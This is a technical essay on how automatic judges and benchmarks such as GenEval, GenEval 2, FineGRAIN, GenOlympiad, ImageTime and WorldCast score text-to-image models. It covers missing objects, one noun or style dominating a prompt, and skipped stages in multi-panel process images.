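One of GenEval's prompts is "a photo of a baseball bat and a fork". An automatic judge should fail an image that shows only the fork and pass one that shows both objects, but every common type of judge can get either one wrong.

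CLIPScore measures the angle between CLIP's vector for the image, $v_I$, and its vector for the prompt, $v_T$:

$$\cos(v_I, v_T) = \frac{v_I \cdot v_T}{\lVert v_I \rVert\,\lVert v_T \rVert}$$

The whole image gets one score, with no separate score for the bat. A sharp picture of only a fork might score 0.31 and a cluttered picture of both objects 0.29, in which case any threshold low enough to accept the second would also accept the first.

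An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognizes and gives it a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. For this prompt, GenEval counts an object as present if the confidence is above 0.3. A bat with a confidence of 0.25 therefore counts as missing, while a rolling pin beside the fork counts as a baseball bat if the detector labels it one with a confidence of 0.35.

Other methods put questions to a VLM judge. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers, and the judge answers them by looking at the image. If $a_i$ is the expected answer to question $i$ and $\hat{a}_i$ is the judge's answer, the score is the share that match:

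$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

For this prompt, the questions might be whether there is a baseball bat, whether there is a fork, and whether the image is a photograph. The image without the bat gets two out of three, or 0.67. The image with both objects gets the same score if the judge overlooks the bat.

VQAScore uses a single question, "Does this image show a photo of a baseball bat and a fork?", and the score is the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". The question suggests what the judge should see. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) found that for some kinds of error, judges were more likely to approve an image when they had seen its prompt. The image with only the fork could easily get a high score.

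Hayes and colleagues also give a real example in which both scores go wrong. They prompted five models for a person hitting a drum with sand on it. In a correct image, the sand flies up, and only Stable Diffusion 3.5 got this right:

| Model | Correct? | VQAScore | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Yes | 0.909 | 0.266 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | No | 0.967 | 0.273 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | No | 0.954 | 0.328 |
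| FLUX.1-dev | No | 0.893 | 0.316 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | No | 0.717 | 0.314 |

The correct image has the lowest CLIPScore of the five and only the third-highest VQAScore. The case is hard because the prompt implies the flying sand without mentioning it.

Larger comparisons also find CLIPScore weak. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Kasaei, Aghayari et al., 2025) compared 12 measures with human ratings of 2,400 images, and CLIPScore was not among the best two in any of eight categories. VQAScore was the best on complex prompts, but no measure was best in every category. Scores from VLM judges also bunched near 1, which makes it hard to tell good images apart. The images came from old models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and none of the eight categories isolates missing objects. On prompts that require knowledge of the world, *KnowVis* (2026) reports that CLIPScore barely correlated with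 human judgments, and in formal science the correlations were slightly negative (about −0.1). *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara et al., 2024) had already objected that developers validate such measures on images that are easy to tell apart.

### From 0.61 to about 0.90

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) uses 553 prompts written from templates, which cover single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colors, positions, and pairs of objects with different colors. All the objects come from the 80 MSCOCO categories because the detector was trained on that dataset. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt.

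The best model in 2023 was IF-XL, with a score of 0.61. On two-object prompts, scores ranged from 0.11 for the older minDALL-E to 0.74 for IF-XL and Stable Diffusion XL. The program agreed with human annotators on 83 percent of images, not far below the 88 percent agreement between annotators. CLIPScore reached 80 percent, with a threshold tuned for each category. It did well on prompts that named only one or two objects but was far behind on counting.

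Recent models score about 0.90, according to Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*. By then the score had stopped being informative, as Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had shown by having people check images from eight models. Three annotators looked at each image, which gave more than 23,000 judgments. These are some of the results with the original prompts, in percent:

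| Model | GenEval's program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Nano Banana | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The program's scores are close to people's on the two oldest models but 17.7 points too low on Nano Banana. The program also puts Qwen-Image six points ahead of Nano Banana, while people put Nano Banana slightly ahead. With rewritten prompts, people gave the four most recent models in the study scores between 94.8 and 96.7 percent, which left little room to tell them apart.

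Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a change in the images. The detector learned from everyday photographs, and newer models' images look less and less like the ones it originally worked well on. The problem may be older than their audit suggests. In the original study, IF-XL already scored 72 percent with human annotators and 61 percent with the program. Human scores also vary between studies. Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 57 percent with the first study's annotators and 42.5 percent with the later study's, but the two groups saw different images and answered different questions.

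GenEval's program makes many of its errors by failing to detect objects that are plainly in the image. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) presents a system that generates an image, checks it against the prompt, and edits or regenerates it if something is wrong. GenEval's program failed 227 of the system's images, but GPT-5.5 rated 190 of those correct. The 190 include all 16 failures on two-object prompts, among them an image for "a baseball bat and a fork" in which the detector had found no bat. Those 16 make up 4 percent of the two-object images, so if GPT-5.5 is right, the detector caused the entire gap between the reported 96 percent and a perfect score. GPT-5.5 can also be wrong. And because the system had already screened its images, false alarms probably make up a smaller share of the failures among ordinary images.

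The same program produced the two-object scores of Infinity and FLUX.1, so the models' true rates of missing objects are uncertain, as is the ranking of models with close scores. Researchers still use the original detector, for example in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026).

### GenEval 2: nearly every object, few complete images

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with 3 to 10 "atoms", which are the separate things the image must show. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms: the number, the color and the animal. The prompts combine 40 objects, half of them not in MSCOCO, with attributes, relations and counts up to seven. No prompt names more than three different objects.

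The best result belonged to Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts. People judged 85.3 percent of its atoms correct, but only 35.8 percent of its images correct in every atom. The lower figure is about what independent failures would produce. If each atom succeeded independently 85.3 percent of the time, 62 percent of images with 3 atoms would be complete ($0.853^3$), as would 20 percent of those with 10. The average over all eight lengths, from 3 to 10 atoms, would be 38 percent. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, pairs of objects failed ten times as often as independent failures would predict. Qwen-Image's low score for complete images isn't evidence of interference, though interference may still have lowered its score for individual atoms.

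Missing objects account for a minority of the errors. Qwen-Image drew the requested objects 99 percent of the time and placed them correctly 60 percent of the time. For the newer FLUX.2-dev, Mun and colleagues report automatic scores of 96 percent for objects, 95 for attributes, 74 for positions, 66 for counts and 51 for verbs such as "chasing".

Those automatic scores come from Soft-TIFA, the judging method that Kamath and colleagues built for the benchmark. It puts one question about each atom to a VLM judge and records the probability $p_i$ of the right answer. Two averages summarize the result:

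$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

For the image with a fork but no bat, the judge might score the fork 0.98 and the bat 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 0.52 and the geometric mean is 0.22, so a missing object lowers the geometric mean much more. The geometric mean also matched human judgments slightly better than VQAScore did (an AUC of 94.5 percent against 92.4). But it doesn't measure the share of correct images, since Nano Banana had a geometric mean of 44.6 while people judged 31.0 percent of its images fully correct.

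VLM judges also become outdated. When Kamath and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen-VL as the judge, VQAScore agreed well with people on image models older than the judge and less well on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's agreement with people declined less, perhaps because a question about one fork is easier to answer than a question about a whole scene.

### When one style dominates the others

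FineGRAIN divides errors more finely, into 27 failure modes. Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for most of them and had people judge the images from five models. FLUX.1-dev had the highest average success rate, 51 percent. It gave objects the right colors in 93 percent of cases, but it never drew the right number in the counting prompts and succeeded on only 7 percent of prompts that reverse a familiar relation, such as a unicorn riding a man.

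The failure closest to keyword dominance occurs when a prompt asks for several styles in one image. One prompt describes a crayon road through a photorealistic forest, with pencil mountains and an oil-painted sky. Hayes and colleagues observe that "typically one style dominates the others". FLUX.1-dev succeeded 5 percent of the time, and the best model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 14 percent. With so few prompts, the difference is only a few images, so it is safe to conclude only that all five models were bad at this.

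One possible cause is competition between the style words. Another is that most training images presumably have one style throughout, so a model may have learned that a crayon road belongs in a crayon landscape. The study doesn't separate these explanations or record whether the same style dominates with every seed.

FineGRAIN's automatic judge uses a question suited to each failure mode, such as how many apples are in the image. Its verdicts matched human judgments 67.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.7 percent for VQAScore. Both figures are far worse than the results on GenEval 2, partly because Hayes and colleagues kept only prompts on which some models succeeded and others failed. A judge that does well on templated prompts with common objects can evidently do badly on more varied ones.

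### GenOlympiad: 801 prompts chosen to be hard

GenOlympiad, from October 2026, consists of 801 prompts in nine areas. One describes 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131, and another describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The median prompt is 169 words long. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 suggest about 1,600 tasks, then removed those that were too easy for five strong image models.

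Scoring begins with easy questions, such as whether the photo shows many dice. If any answer is no, the image gets zero. Otherwise the program moves on to the hard questions, about two per prompt. The strict score is the share of images that pass all of them, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. For most tasks, the judge first marks its evidence on the image, for instance by drawing a box around every die, and ordinary code then counts the boxes. On 117 hard questions, this raised the judge's agreement with people from 68.4 to 91.5 percent.

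| Model | Strict | Relaxed | Strict, counterfactual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (drawing by code) | 40.5 | 56.1 | 38.4 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 | 27.8 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 | 24.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 | 23.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.5 | 10.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Nano Banana Pro clearly leads the image models overall. Its lead is less certain on counterfactual prompts, which contradict everyday expectations, because GPT-Image-2.5's score on them fell from 23.0 to 18.4 when Hu and colleagues reran the model. The filtering also disadvantages the five models used to select the prompts, including GPT-Image-2, which scored 10.2. Its successor's improvement may therefore be smaller than it looks.

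GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's language model, writes a web page with a program that draws the picture, instead of generating an image from noise or image tokens. The program can place exactly 23 dice with a loop, and drawing each die doesn't depend on how attention is divided among the words of the prompt. But GPT-4.1 rated the appearance of the results lower, at 4.61 out of 10, compared with 5.08 for Nano Banana Pro and 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

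### Rewriting the prompt as an experiment

GPT-6 Astra differs from an image model both in how it reasons and in how it draws. Prompt rewriting helps to separate the two, because a language model can do the reasoning while the image model still does the drawing. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, and also tested GPT-5.6 Sol drawing by code. The strict scores were:

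| Area | GPT-Image-2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting | GPT-5.6 Sol, by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated calculations | 6.5 | 55.8 | 53.3 |
| Accurate text | 30.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 |
| Counterfactual prompts | 23.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Quantity and precision | 13.2 | 24.3 | 31.6 |
| Spatial and 3D reasoning | 18.4 | 12.5 | 28.2 |
| Overall | 14.9 | 33.0 | 37.5 |

Drawing the dice requires first finding 23 numbers that add up to 131. GPT-5.6 Sol can presumably do this and put the numbers in the prompt. With prompts like this, GPT-Image-2.5 does about as well on calculation tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol's own code, so most of its failures without this help must have come from working out what to draw.

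Rewriting didn't help with spatial prompts, however. The score dropped from 18.4 to 12.5, but that is only about five images, and the relaxed score barely changed. Code did much better, so the difficulty is probably in the drawing itself or in describing a precise layout in words.

A second rewriter, PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall strict score at 15.1. More elaborate wording is therefore not enough for these prompts, and the rewriter has to solve the problem. However, GPT-Image-2.5 may have its own hidden rewriter, as GPT Image 1.5 does, in which case the test compares one rewriter with two in a row.

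Drawing a cat and a frog requires no calculation, so results on simpler prompts are more relevant to missing objects. In the human audit of the original GenEval, rewriting the prompts raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 73.1 to 95.3 percent, which removed more than four-fifths of its failures. On GenEval 2, rewriting raised the share of fully correct images from 15.3 to 29.5 percent for FLUX.1-dev, but only from 31.0 to 32.3 percent for Nano Banana.

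FLUX.1-dev was evidently capable of drawing most of what it had missed. One likely reason for the failures is that developers often train image models on long, detailed captions written by other models, so a short prompt is unlike the training data. Rewording a prompt also seems to help in a way that changing the seed does not. When Mun and colleagues removed the rewritten prompts from their system, its GenEval 2 score fell from 71.5 to 59.7, the largest drop from removing any component, even though the system generated more images per prompt.

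But a rewrite changes length, word order, detail and nouns all at once. Wang and colleagues found that repeating the missing words hardly helped Stable Diffusion XL, so something other than repetition must matter. A more revealing experiment would add detail to the description of only one object. If a longer description of the fork made the bat disappear more often, the two descriptions would be competing.

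### Which word won?

GenEval gives the same failing score to an image with only a fork, which might be a case of dominance, and an image with neither object, which is not. The DvD Score is high only when one concept is present and the other is absent. GenEval's program does record which objects it couldn't find, and the original protocol uses four images per prompt, so researchers could check whether the bat is always the missing object. Ghosh and colleagues used such records to show that IF-XL tends to put the first object named to the left of the second.

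Most scores also don't measure what a model adds beyond the prompt. If "videogame, plumber" produces Mario, a judge that checks for a plumber and a video game will pass the image. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* is an exception, because its VLM judge also answers four yes-or-no questions about unrequested visual styles. A similar question about recognizable characters would detect Mario.

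GenOlympiad reveals even less about missing nouns, since its hard questions mostly concern sums, angles, counts and consistency. An image with a missing object will often fail an easy question, but that zero looks the same as a zero for dice with the wrong total. The program also withholds a task if the judge can't locate its evidence, which can happen when the image contains the wrong objects, so some of these images may drop out of the average.

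The counterfactual prompts are the most similar to the tea cup of iced coke. One describes a football team celebrating its loss, although teams usually celebrate wins. A low score on that prompt could come from this learned association, but also from any other constraint in a long prompt. GPT-Image-2.5 received the same score on 702 of the 801 tasks in two runs, so its results are fairly stable. But two zeros on a task can come from two different mistakes, so they don't establish dominance, which requires the same concept to override the rest of the prompt repeatedly.

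The high object scores on GenEval 2 come from random combinations of common things such as flamingos, bagels and umbrellas. Neuschwanstein Castle and a coaster are a much harder pair, at least for older models, and a model that draws 99 percent of common objects could still leave out the coaster. Researchers could easily test this with GenEval 2's templates by replacing one of the two objects with a landmark, generating a few dozen images of each version, and counting how often the other object is missing.

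## Recipe steps and four-panel prompts: when the progression is dropped

The picture of butter came from a recipe for cheesy garlic bread. In one step, the cook combines flour, salt and garlic powder in a bowl. In the next, the cook adds a cup of butter, cut into small pieces, and mixes until crumbly. Stable Diffusion received only the butter step and drew butter. Tabassum and colleagues attribute this to information missing from the step. A cook knows that the bowl already contains flour, but the image model would have to infer it.

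The words "mixture" and "crumbly" in the step do describe the result, though, and the picture showed neither. Butter is also the only ingredient mentioned, so this could equally be a case of one noun dominating the prompt, as the castle dominates the coaster.

### Describing the result of a step

Tabassum and colleagues supply the missing information by having the language model GPT-3.5 turn each recipe step into a description of a picture. GPT-3.5 sums up the step in one verb, lists the state of the objects before and after it, and describes the "after" state as an image. For the butter step, it describes a bowl containing a crumbly mixture of flour, salt, garlic powder and small pieces of butter. Stable Diffusion makes 20 images from this description, and the program keeps the one that best matches the description.

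The researchers tested the method on 1,000 recipes. A VLM judge scored each picture from 0 to 100 on how well it showed the step and its result. Another program received the pictures of the first five steps in random order and tried to put them back in the right order.

| Input to Stable Diffusion | Match with the step | Steps sorted into the right place |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe step | 72.0 | 22.1% |
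| A description of the result | 75.2 | 25.5% |
| The same, written with knowledge of earlier steps | 75.3 | 26.8% |
| The same, keeping the best of 20 images | 77.1 | 27.5% |

Random guessing would put 20 percent of the steps in the right place, so 22.1 percent is barely better than chance and 27.5 percent is still low. The pictures may contain few clues to their order, or the sorting program may be bad at finding them. Running the program on the real photographs from the recipes would help show which.

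Describing the result raised the match by 3.1 points, and telling GPT-3.5 about the earlier steps added only 0.1. The second gain should have been much larger if the unmentioned flour were the main problem, unless GPT-3.5 had already guessed the flour from the recipe's title. Or Stable Diffusion may do better with a description of a finished state than with an instruction, even when the instruction leaves nothing out.

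Tabassum and colleagues also found support for the emphasis on states when they removed only the before-and-after comparison from the full method, and the match fell from 77.1 to 74.3. A simpler request to GPT-3.5, with no worked example and no reasoning about states, gave 71.9, about the same as the original recipe step. These differences are small, and the judge's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (0.57 on a sample of 30 images).

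Even a good description can produce the wrong picture. Some of Stable Diffusion's images from the description of the crumbly mixture lacked the crumbly texture. The model also failed to draw a beaten egg for the step "Beat the egg with a fork", although the step states the change. Tabassum and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned what a beaten egg looks like. Alternatively, most training pictures with "egg" in the caption may show whole eggs, in which case the failure resembles the one where a glass replaces the tea cup.

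### Pouring milk in four panels

Each recipe picture has to show only one state. Wu and Huang ask for four in a single image. Their benchmark, ImageTime, has 750 prompts, two for each of 375 actions such as peeling an apple or opening an umbrella. Every prompt describes all four stages and asks for them in a two-by-two grid. For someone pouring milk from a bottle into a glass, the panels should look roughly like this:

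| Panel | What it should show | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | A full bottle stands beside an empty glass | The glass already contains milk |
| Onset | The bottle tilts over the glass and milk starts to flow | The panel repeats the first one |
| Transition | Milk is flowing, the glass is half full and the bottle is emptier | The glass fills although nobody is pouring |
| Final state | The glass is full and the bottle contains less milk | The bottle is as full as it was at the start |

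If the second panel shows a full glass, the final state has come too early. If the second and third panels are nearly identical, the model has repeated a phase. If the bottle never tilts, the model has skipped the pouring. Wu and Huang found all three kinds of error, along with backgrounds that change and objects that jump from place to place between panels. A judge that checks only for a bottle, a glass and some milk could pass every panel despite these errors.

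The researchers made one image per prompt with each of eight models. GPT-5.5 then rated the images from 0 to 10 on two sets of criteria, one for broad abilities such as temporal order and one for detailed evidence such as visible changes of state. The overall score is the average of the two sets' means:

| Model | Overall score |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 7.86 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 7.45 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 7.16 |
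| FLUX.2 Pro | 6.10 |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 5.41 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 5.32 |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 4.98 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.57 |

The score of 7.86 averages ratings of nine broad abilities, so it doesn't mean that 79 percent of the sequences were correct. These abilities include visual quality and object consistency, on which a sequence with missing stages can still do well. For example, an image rated 9 on six abilities but 3 on motion, temporal order and causality would average 7. The scoring rules limit this effect by capping the ratings of images with serious errors, but the overall score doesn't measure how often a model drops a stage.

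The models differed most on motion, temporal order, causality and following constraints, such as leaving a cup untouched. Several got reasonable ratings for visual quality but much lower ones for the process. The weaker models can evidently draw the scene but have trouble changing it in the right order.

Stable Diffusion XL's score is weak evidence of how well it handles time, because many of its images didn't have four usable panels. The model may also not have received the whole prompt. A description of four panels can easily exceed its text encoder's token limit, and the final stages would be cut first.

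GPT Image 2 may have had a small advantage because it was the only model Wu and Huang used to make trial images. They then rewrote 170 prompts that had led to obvious mismatches, such as an action in an unsuitable place. They also call GPT-5.5 an imperfect substitute for human judges, especially when the evidence is a small point of contact or a partly hidden object.

The best models can draw well over four panels. Wu and Huang show a cherry blossom opening over 32 panels, drawn by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They didn't score these longer sequences, but they noticed that some phases were repeated or skipped.

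### Does training on single pictures cause the problem?

Most image models learn from separate captioned pictures, and a photograph of a full glass doesn't show the pouring. In *Envision*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this training encourages models to match static patterns and makes it harder for them to represent processes.

Their benchmark consists of 1,000 sequences of four stages, three-quarters of them from the natural sciences and the rest from history and culture. In one, a white billiard ball hits a red one. The white ball should slow down or stop and the red one should roll away. Unlike ImageTime, Envision has a separate prompt for each stage, and each prompt mentions its place in the sequence. GPT-4o rated the results of 15 models for consistency ($C$), physical plausibility ($P$) and aesthetics ($A$), which the researchers combined as

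$$S = 0.4\,C + 0.4\,P + 0.2\,A$$

GPT-4o's own image generator came first with 73.8 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash Image with 67.2. Qwen-Image scored 61.6 and FLUX.1-dev 53.4, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Flash came last with 46.9. FLUX.1-dev scored 75.7 for artistic quality but only 41.0 for consistency over space and time. Even the best consistency score, from GPT-4o's generator, was only 67.4.

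GPT-4o also helped write the prompts, so its first place deserves some caution. Tian and colleagues chose it as the judge because its ratings agreed well with those of five human experts, but GPT-4o had generated all the images in that comparison.

The results fit the claim about training on single images, but Tian and colleagues inferred that cause without testing it. They compared finished models that differ in size, design and training data, and didn't retrain any. A model like FLUX.1-dev presumably also draws each stage without the previous picture as input. If so, the billiard table could change between pictures however well the model had learned how collisions work.

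Two FLUX.1 Kontext models, which also edit existing pictures, provide weak support for the claim. They scored 46.1 and 48.5 for consistency over space and time, compared with 41.0 for FLUX.1-dev. Learning to edit involves learning how one picture can turn into another, but the Kontext models probably differ from FLUX.1-dev in other ways too.

A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same video frames and captions, one with the frames four at a time, in order, and the other with each frame separately. If only the first copy learned to draw the bottle tilting before the glass fills, that would be good evidence that training on single images causes the failure.

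### One picture after another

*WorldCast* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes video systems in its comparison, which gives some indication of whether training on video is enough. Its benchmark has 320 tasks, each with at least one reference image. The input for one task shows a robot, a drawer with four oranges and several bowls. The model has to show the robot putting three oranges into the large bowl, one per picture, and the fourth into a small bowl.

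GPT-5.5 scored the sequences for task completion, causality and visual consistency, using human-written hints for each task. For videos, an AI agent first picked out the frames that showed the required states. When six experts compared pairs of results from five systems, their preferences closely matched the automatic scores.

| System | Type | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 | Image | 72.8 |
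| GPT Image 2 | Image | 66.2 |
| Seedance 2.0 | Video | 47.2 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Image | 42.8 |
| Gemini Omni | Video | 41.6 |
| Wan 3.0 | Video | 39.9 |
| SenseNova-U1 (best open model) | Image | 20.1 |
| Qwen-Image | Image | 5.6 |

All three video systems did much better than the open image models but much worse than the two GPT models, so learning from video is not enough for these tasks. It may still help, and Yan and colleagues suggest that the GPT models might have learned from video too.

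These scores aren't comparable with ImageTime's, because WorldCast also requires a system to interpret reference images. A system can score low because it misread a diagram or misplaced an object, even if it showed every stage. Qwen-Image's 5.6 is therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a purely written sequence.

GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro normally produced the pictures one after another. Yan and colleagues also had them draw all the states in a single grid, as in ImageTime:

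| Tasks | GPT-Image-2.5, one by one | GPT-Image-2.5, grid | Nano Banana Pro, one by one | Nano Banana Pro, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.8 | 50.1 | 42.8 | 40.6 |
| Prompt gives the steps | 85.6 | 57.8 | 36.2 | 39.8 |
| Prompt gives only the goal | 66.1 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 42.0 |
| Physical events | 69.6 | 61.8 | 56.1 | 43.2 |
| Logic and rules | 74.3 | 23.0 | 41.4 | 31.6 |

Drawing a grid lowered GPT-Image-2.5's score by almost 23 points but Nano Banana Pro's by only about 2. One likely reason is that GPT-Image-2.5 worked with the language model GPT-6 Astra, which could guide each picture in turn, whereas a grid requires the system to settle every stage at once. The panels in a grid are also smaller, which may matter for puzzles and game boards, where one misplaced piece makes the state wrong.

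Mistakes can build up when a model generates one picture at a time. Over 195 four-step tasks, Nano Banana Pro's accuracy fell from 67.7 percent on the first picture to 48.7 percent on the fourth. When it was paired with GPT-6 Astra, accuracy fell much less, from 82.6 to 76.4 percent.

GPT-6 Astra also raised Nano Banana Pro's overall score from 42.8 to 61.2. Letting the language model inspect the pictures and request corrections raised it further, to 72.5. For GPT-Image-2.5, the same kind of inspection raised the score from 72.8 to 80.2, or to 82.4 when GPT-6 Astra first worked out the process with code. With better guidance, the image models could evidently draw many of the states they had missed.

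### Four explanations for a missing sequence

**One picture shows one moment.** A half-burned candle is a reasonable result for "a candle burning down", because the prompt doesn't specify several stages and a single picture without panels can't easily show the whole process. This probably explains many static pictures, but not the butter example, because a single picture can show a crumbly mixture.

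It also can't explain the errors in ImageTime, where every prompt asks for four panels. The grid comparison in WorldCast shows that the format matters a lot for one system and little for another, but both formats have room for every state. None of these studies compares a model's output for the same process with and without a request for panels, which would be the most direct test.

**The prompt doesn't state the later stages.** Describing the result of a recipe step improved the match, which supports this explanation, although knowledge of the earlier steps added almost nothing. WorldCast includes both tasks that spell out the steps and tasks that give only a goal. GPT-Image-2.5 scored much higher with the steps (85.6 against 66.1), as did GPT Image 2 (74.2 against 59.6), but Nano Banana Pro scored lower (36.2 against 43.5). The two groups of tasks contain different scenes, so some of these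 differences may not come from the wording.

The improvement from GPT-6 Astra's help doesn't fit this explanation well either. If GPT-6 Astra mainly filled in unstated stages, Nano Banana Pro should have gained most on tasks that gave only a goal, but it gained 13 points on those and 23 on tasks that already listed the steps. ImageTime is the clearest evidence that unstated stages aren't the whole problem, since its prompts describe all four stages and models still skip or repeat them.

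The butter picture looks like a case of one noun dominating the prompt, and the beaten egg might be another. But Tabassum and colleagues don't report how often the original butter step failed across different seeds, and they didn't try replacing "butter" with another word.

Dominance between nouns poorly describes many failures in ImageTime. If all four panels show a full glass of milk beside a bottle, all the objects are present, but the pouring and the change from empty to full are missing. This matches FLUX.2-dev's results on GenEval 2, which were much better for objects than for verbs.

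The words for different stages might still compete. In an ordinary grid, the panel that should show an empty glass can also attend to the word "full", which is meant for the last panel. *Why Settle for One?* (2025) describes a method that prevents this in FLUX.1-dev. A language model writes a separate prompt for each panel and a shared prompt about what should stay the same. The method denoises the panels separately for the first 2 of 20 steps, then joins them into a grid. From then on, each panel can attend to its own prompt, the shared prompt and the other panels, but not to the other panels' prompts.

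The method scored 0.356 for logical consistency on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.328 when FLUX.1 drew each picture separately from prompts written by Google's Gemini. The tasks included character sets and product designs as well as processes. The method also used different prompts and let the panels influence each other, so the small gain doesn't show that words from different stages had been competing. Turning off only the attention restriction, with the same prompts and seeds, would isolate its effect.

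A prompt rewriter might drop the progression by condensing four stages into one attractive scene. Tabassum and colleagues found a small example of this kind of loss when they gave GPT-3.5 a simple request to describe the butter step as a picture. Its description left out the crumbly texture and focused on the flour, salt and garlic powder from the earlier step. An image model that followed this description exactly would have drawn the wrong stage.

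Most of the evidence, however, shows that rewriting prompts helps. It improved the recipe results once GPT-3.5 had to reason about states, and it improved Nano Banana Pro's results in WorldCast. In *Why Settle for One?*, splitting each instruction into separate prompts raised GPT-4o's score for logical consistency from 0.383 to 0.416. These rewriters had instructions to preserve the states or the relations between pictures, but a hidden rewriter in a commercial product may have different instructions. With an open model, a researcher could save the rewritten prompt and check whether it still contains all four stages.

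### Testing whether "butter" is to blame

ImageTime, Envision and WorldCast record missing or incorrect stages, but none of them tests whether a particular noun caused the error. The butter example would be a convenient place to start. A researcher could give Stable Diffusion four prompts, with a few dozen seeds for each:

- the original step, which says to add butter and mix until the mixture is crumbly
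- the same step with "fat" in place of "butter"
- a description of a bowl containing a crumbly mixture of flour and butter
- the same description with "fat" in place of "butter"

If both versions with "fat" produced a crumbly mixture and both with "butter" produced plain butter, the noun would be the likely cause. If both descriptions worked and both instructions failed, the better explanation would be that the instructions don't state the result. If all four failed, Stable Diffusion probably can't draw a crumbly mixture, and neither explanation would be needed.

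The same approach could work for four-panel prompts. A researcher could keep the four stages of pouring, change only the liquid or the container, and count how often each stage goes missing. If the full glass appears too early with milk but not with paint, the cause may be the pictures the model associates with milk. If it appears too early with every liquid, the model more likely has trouble with the order of the stages.
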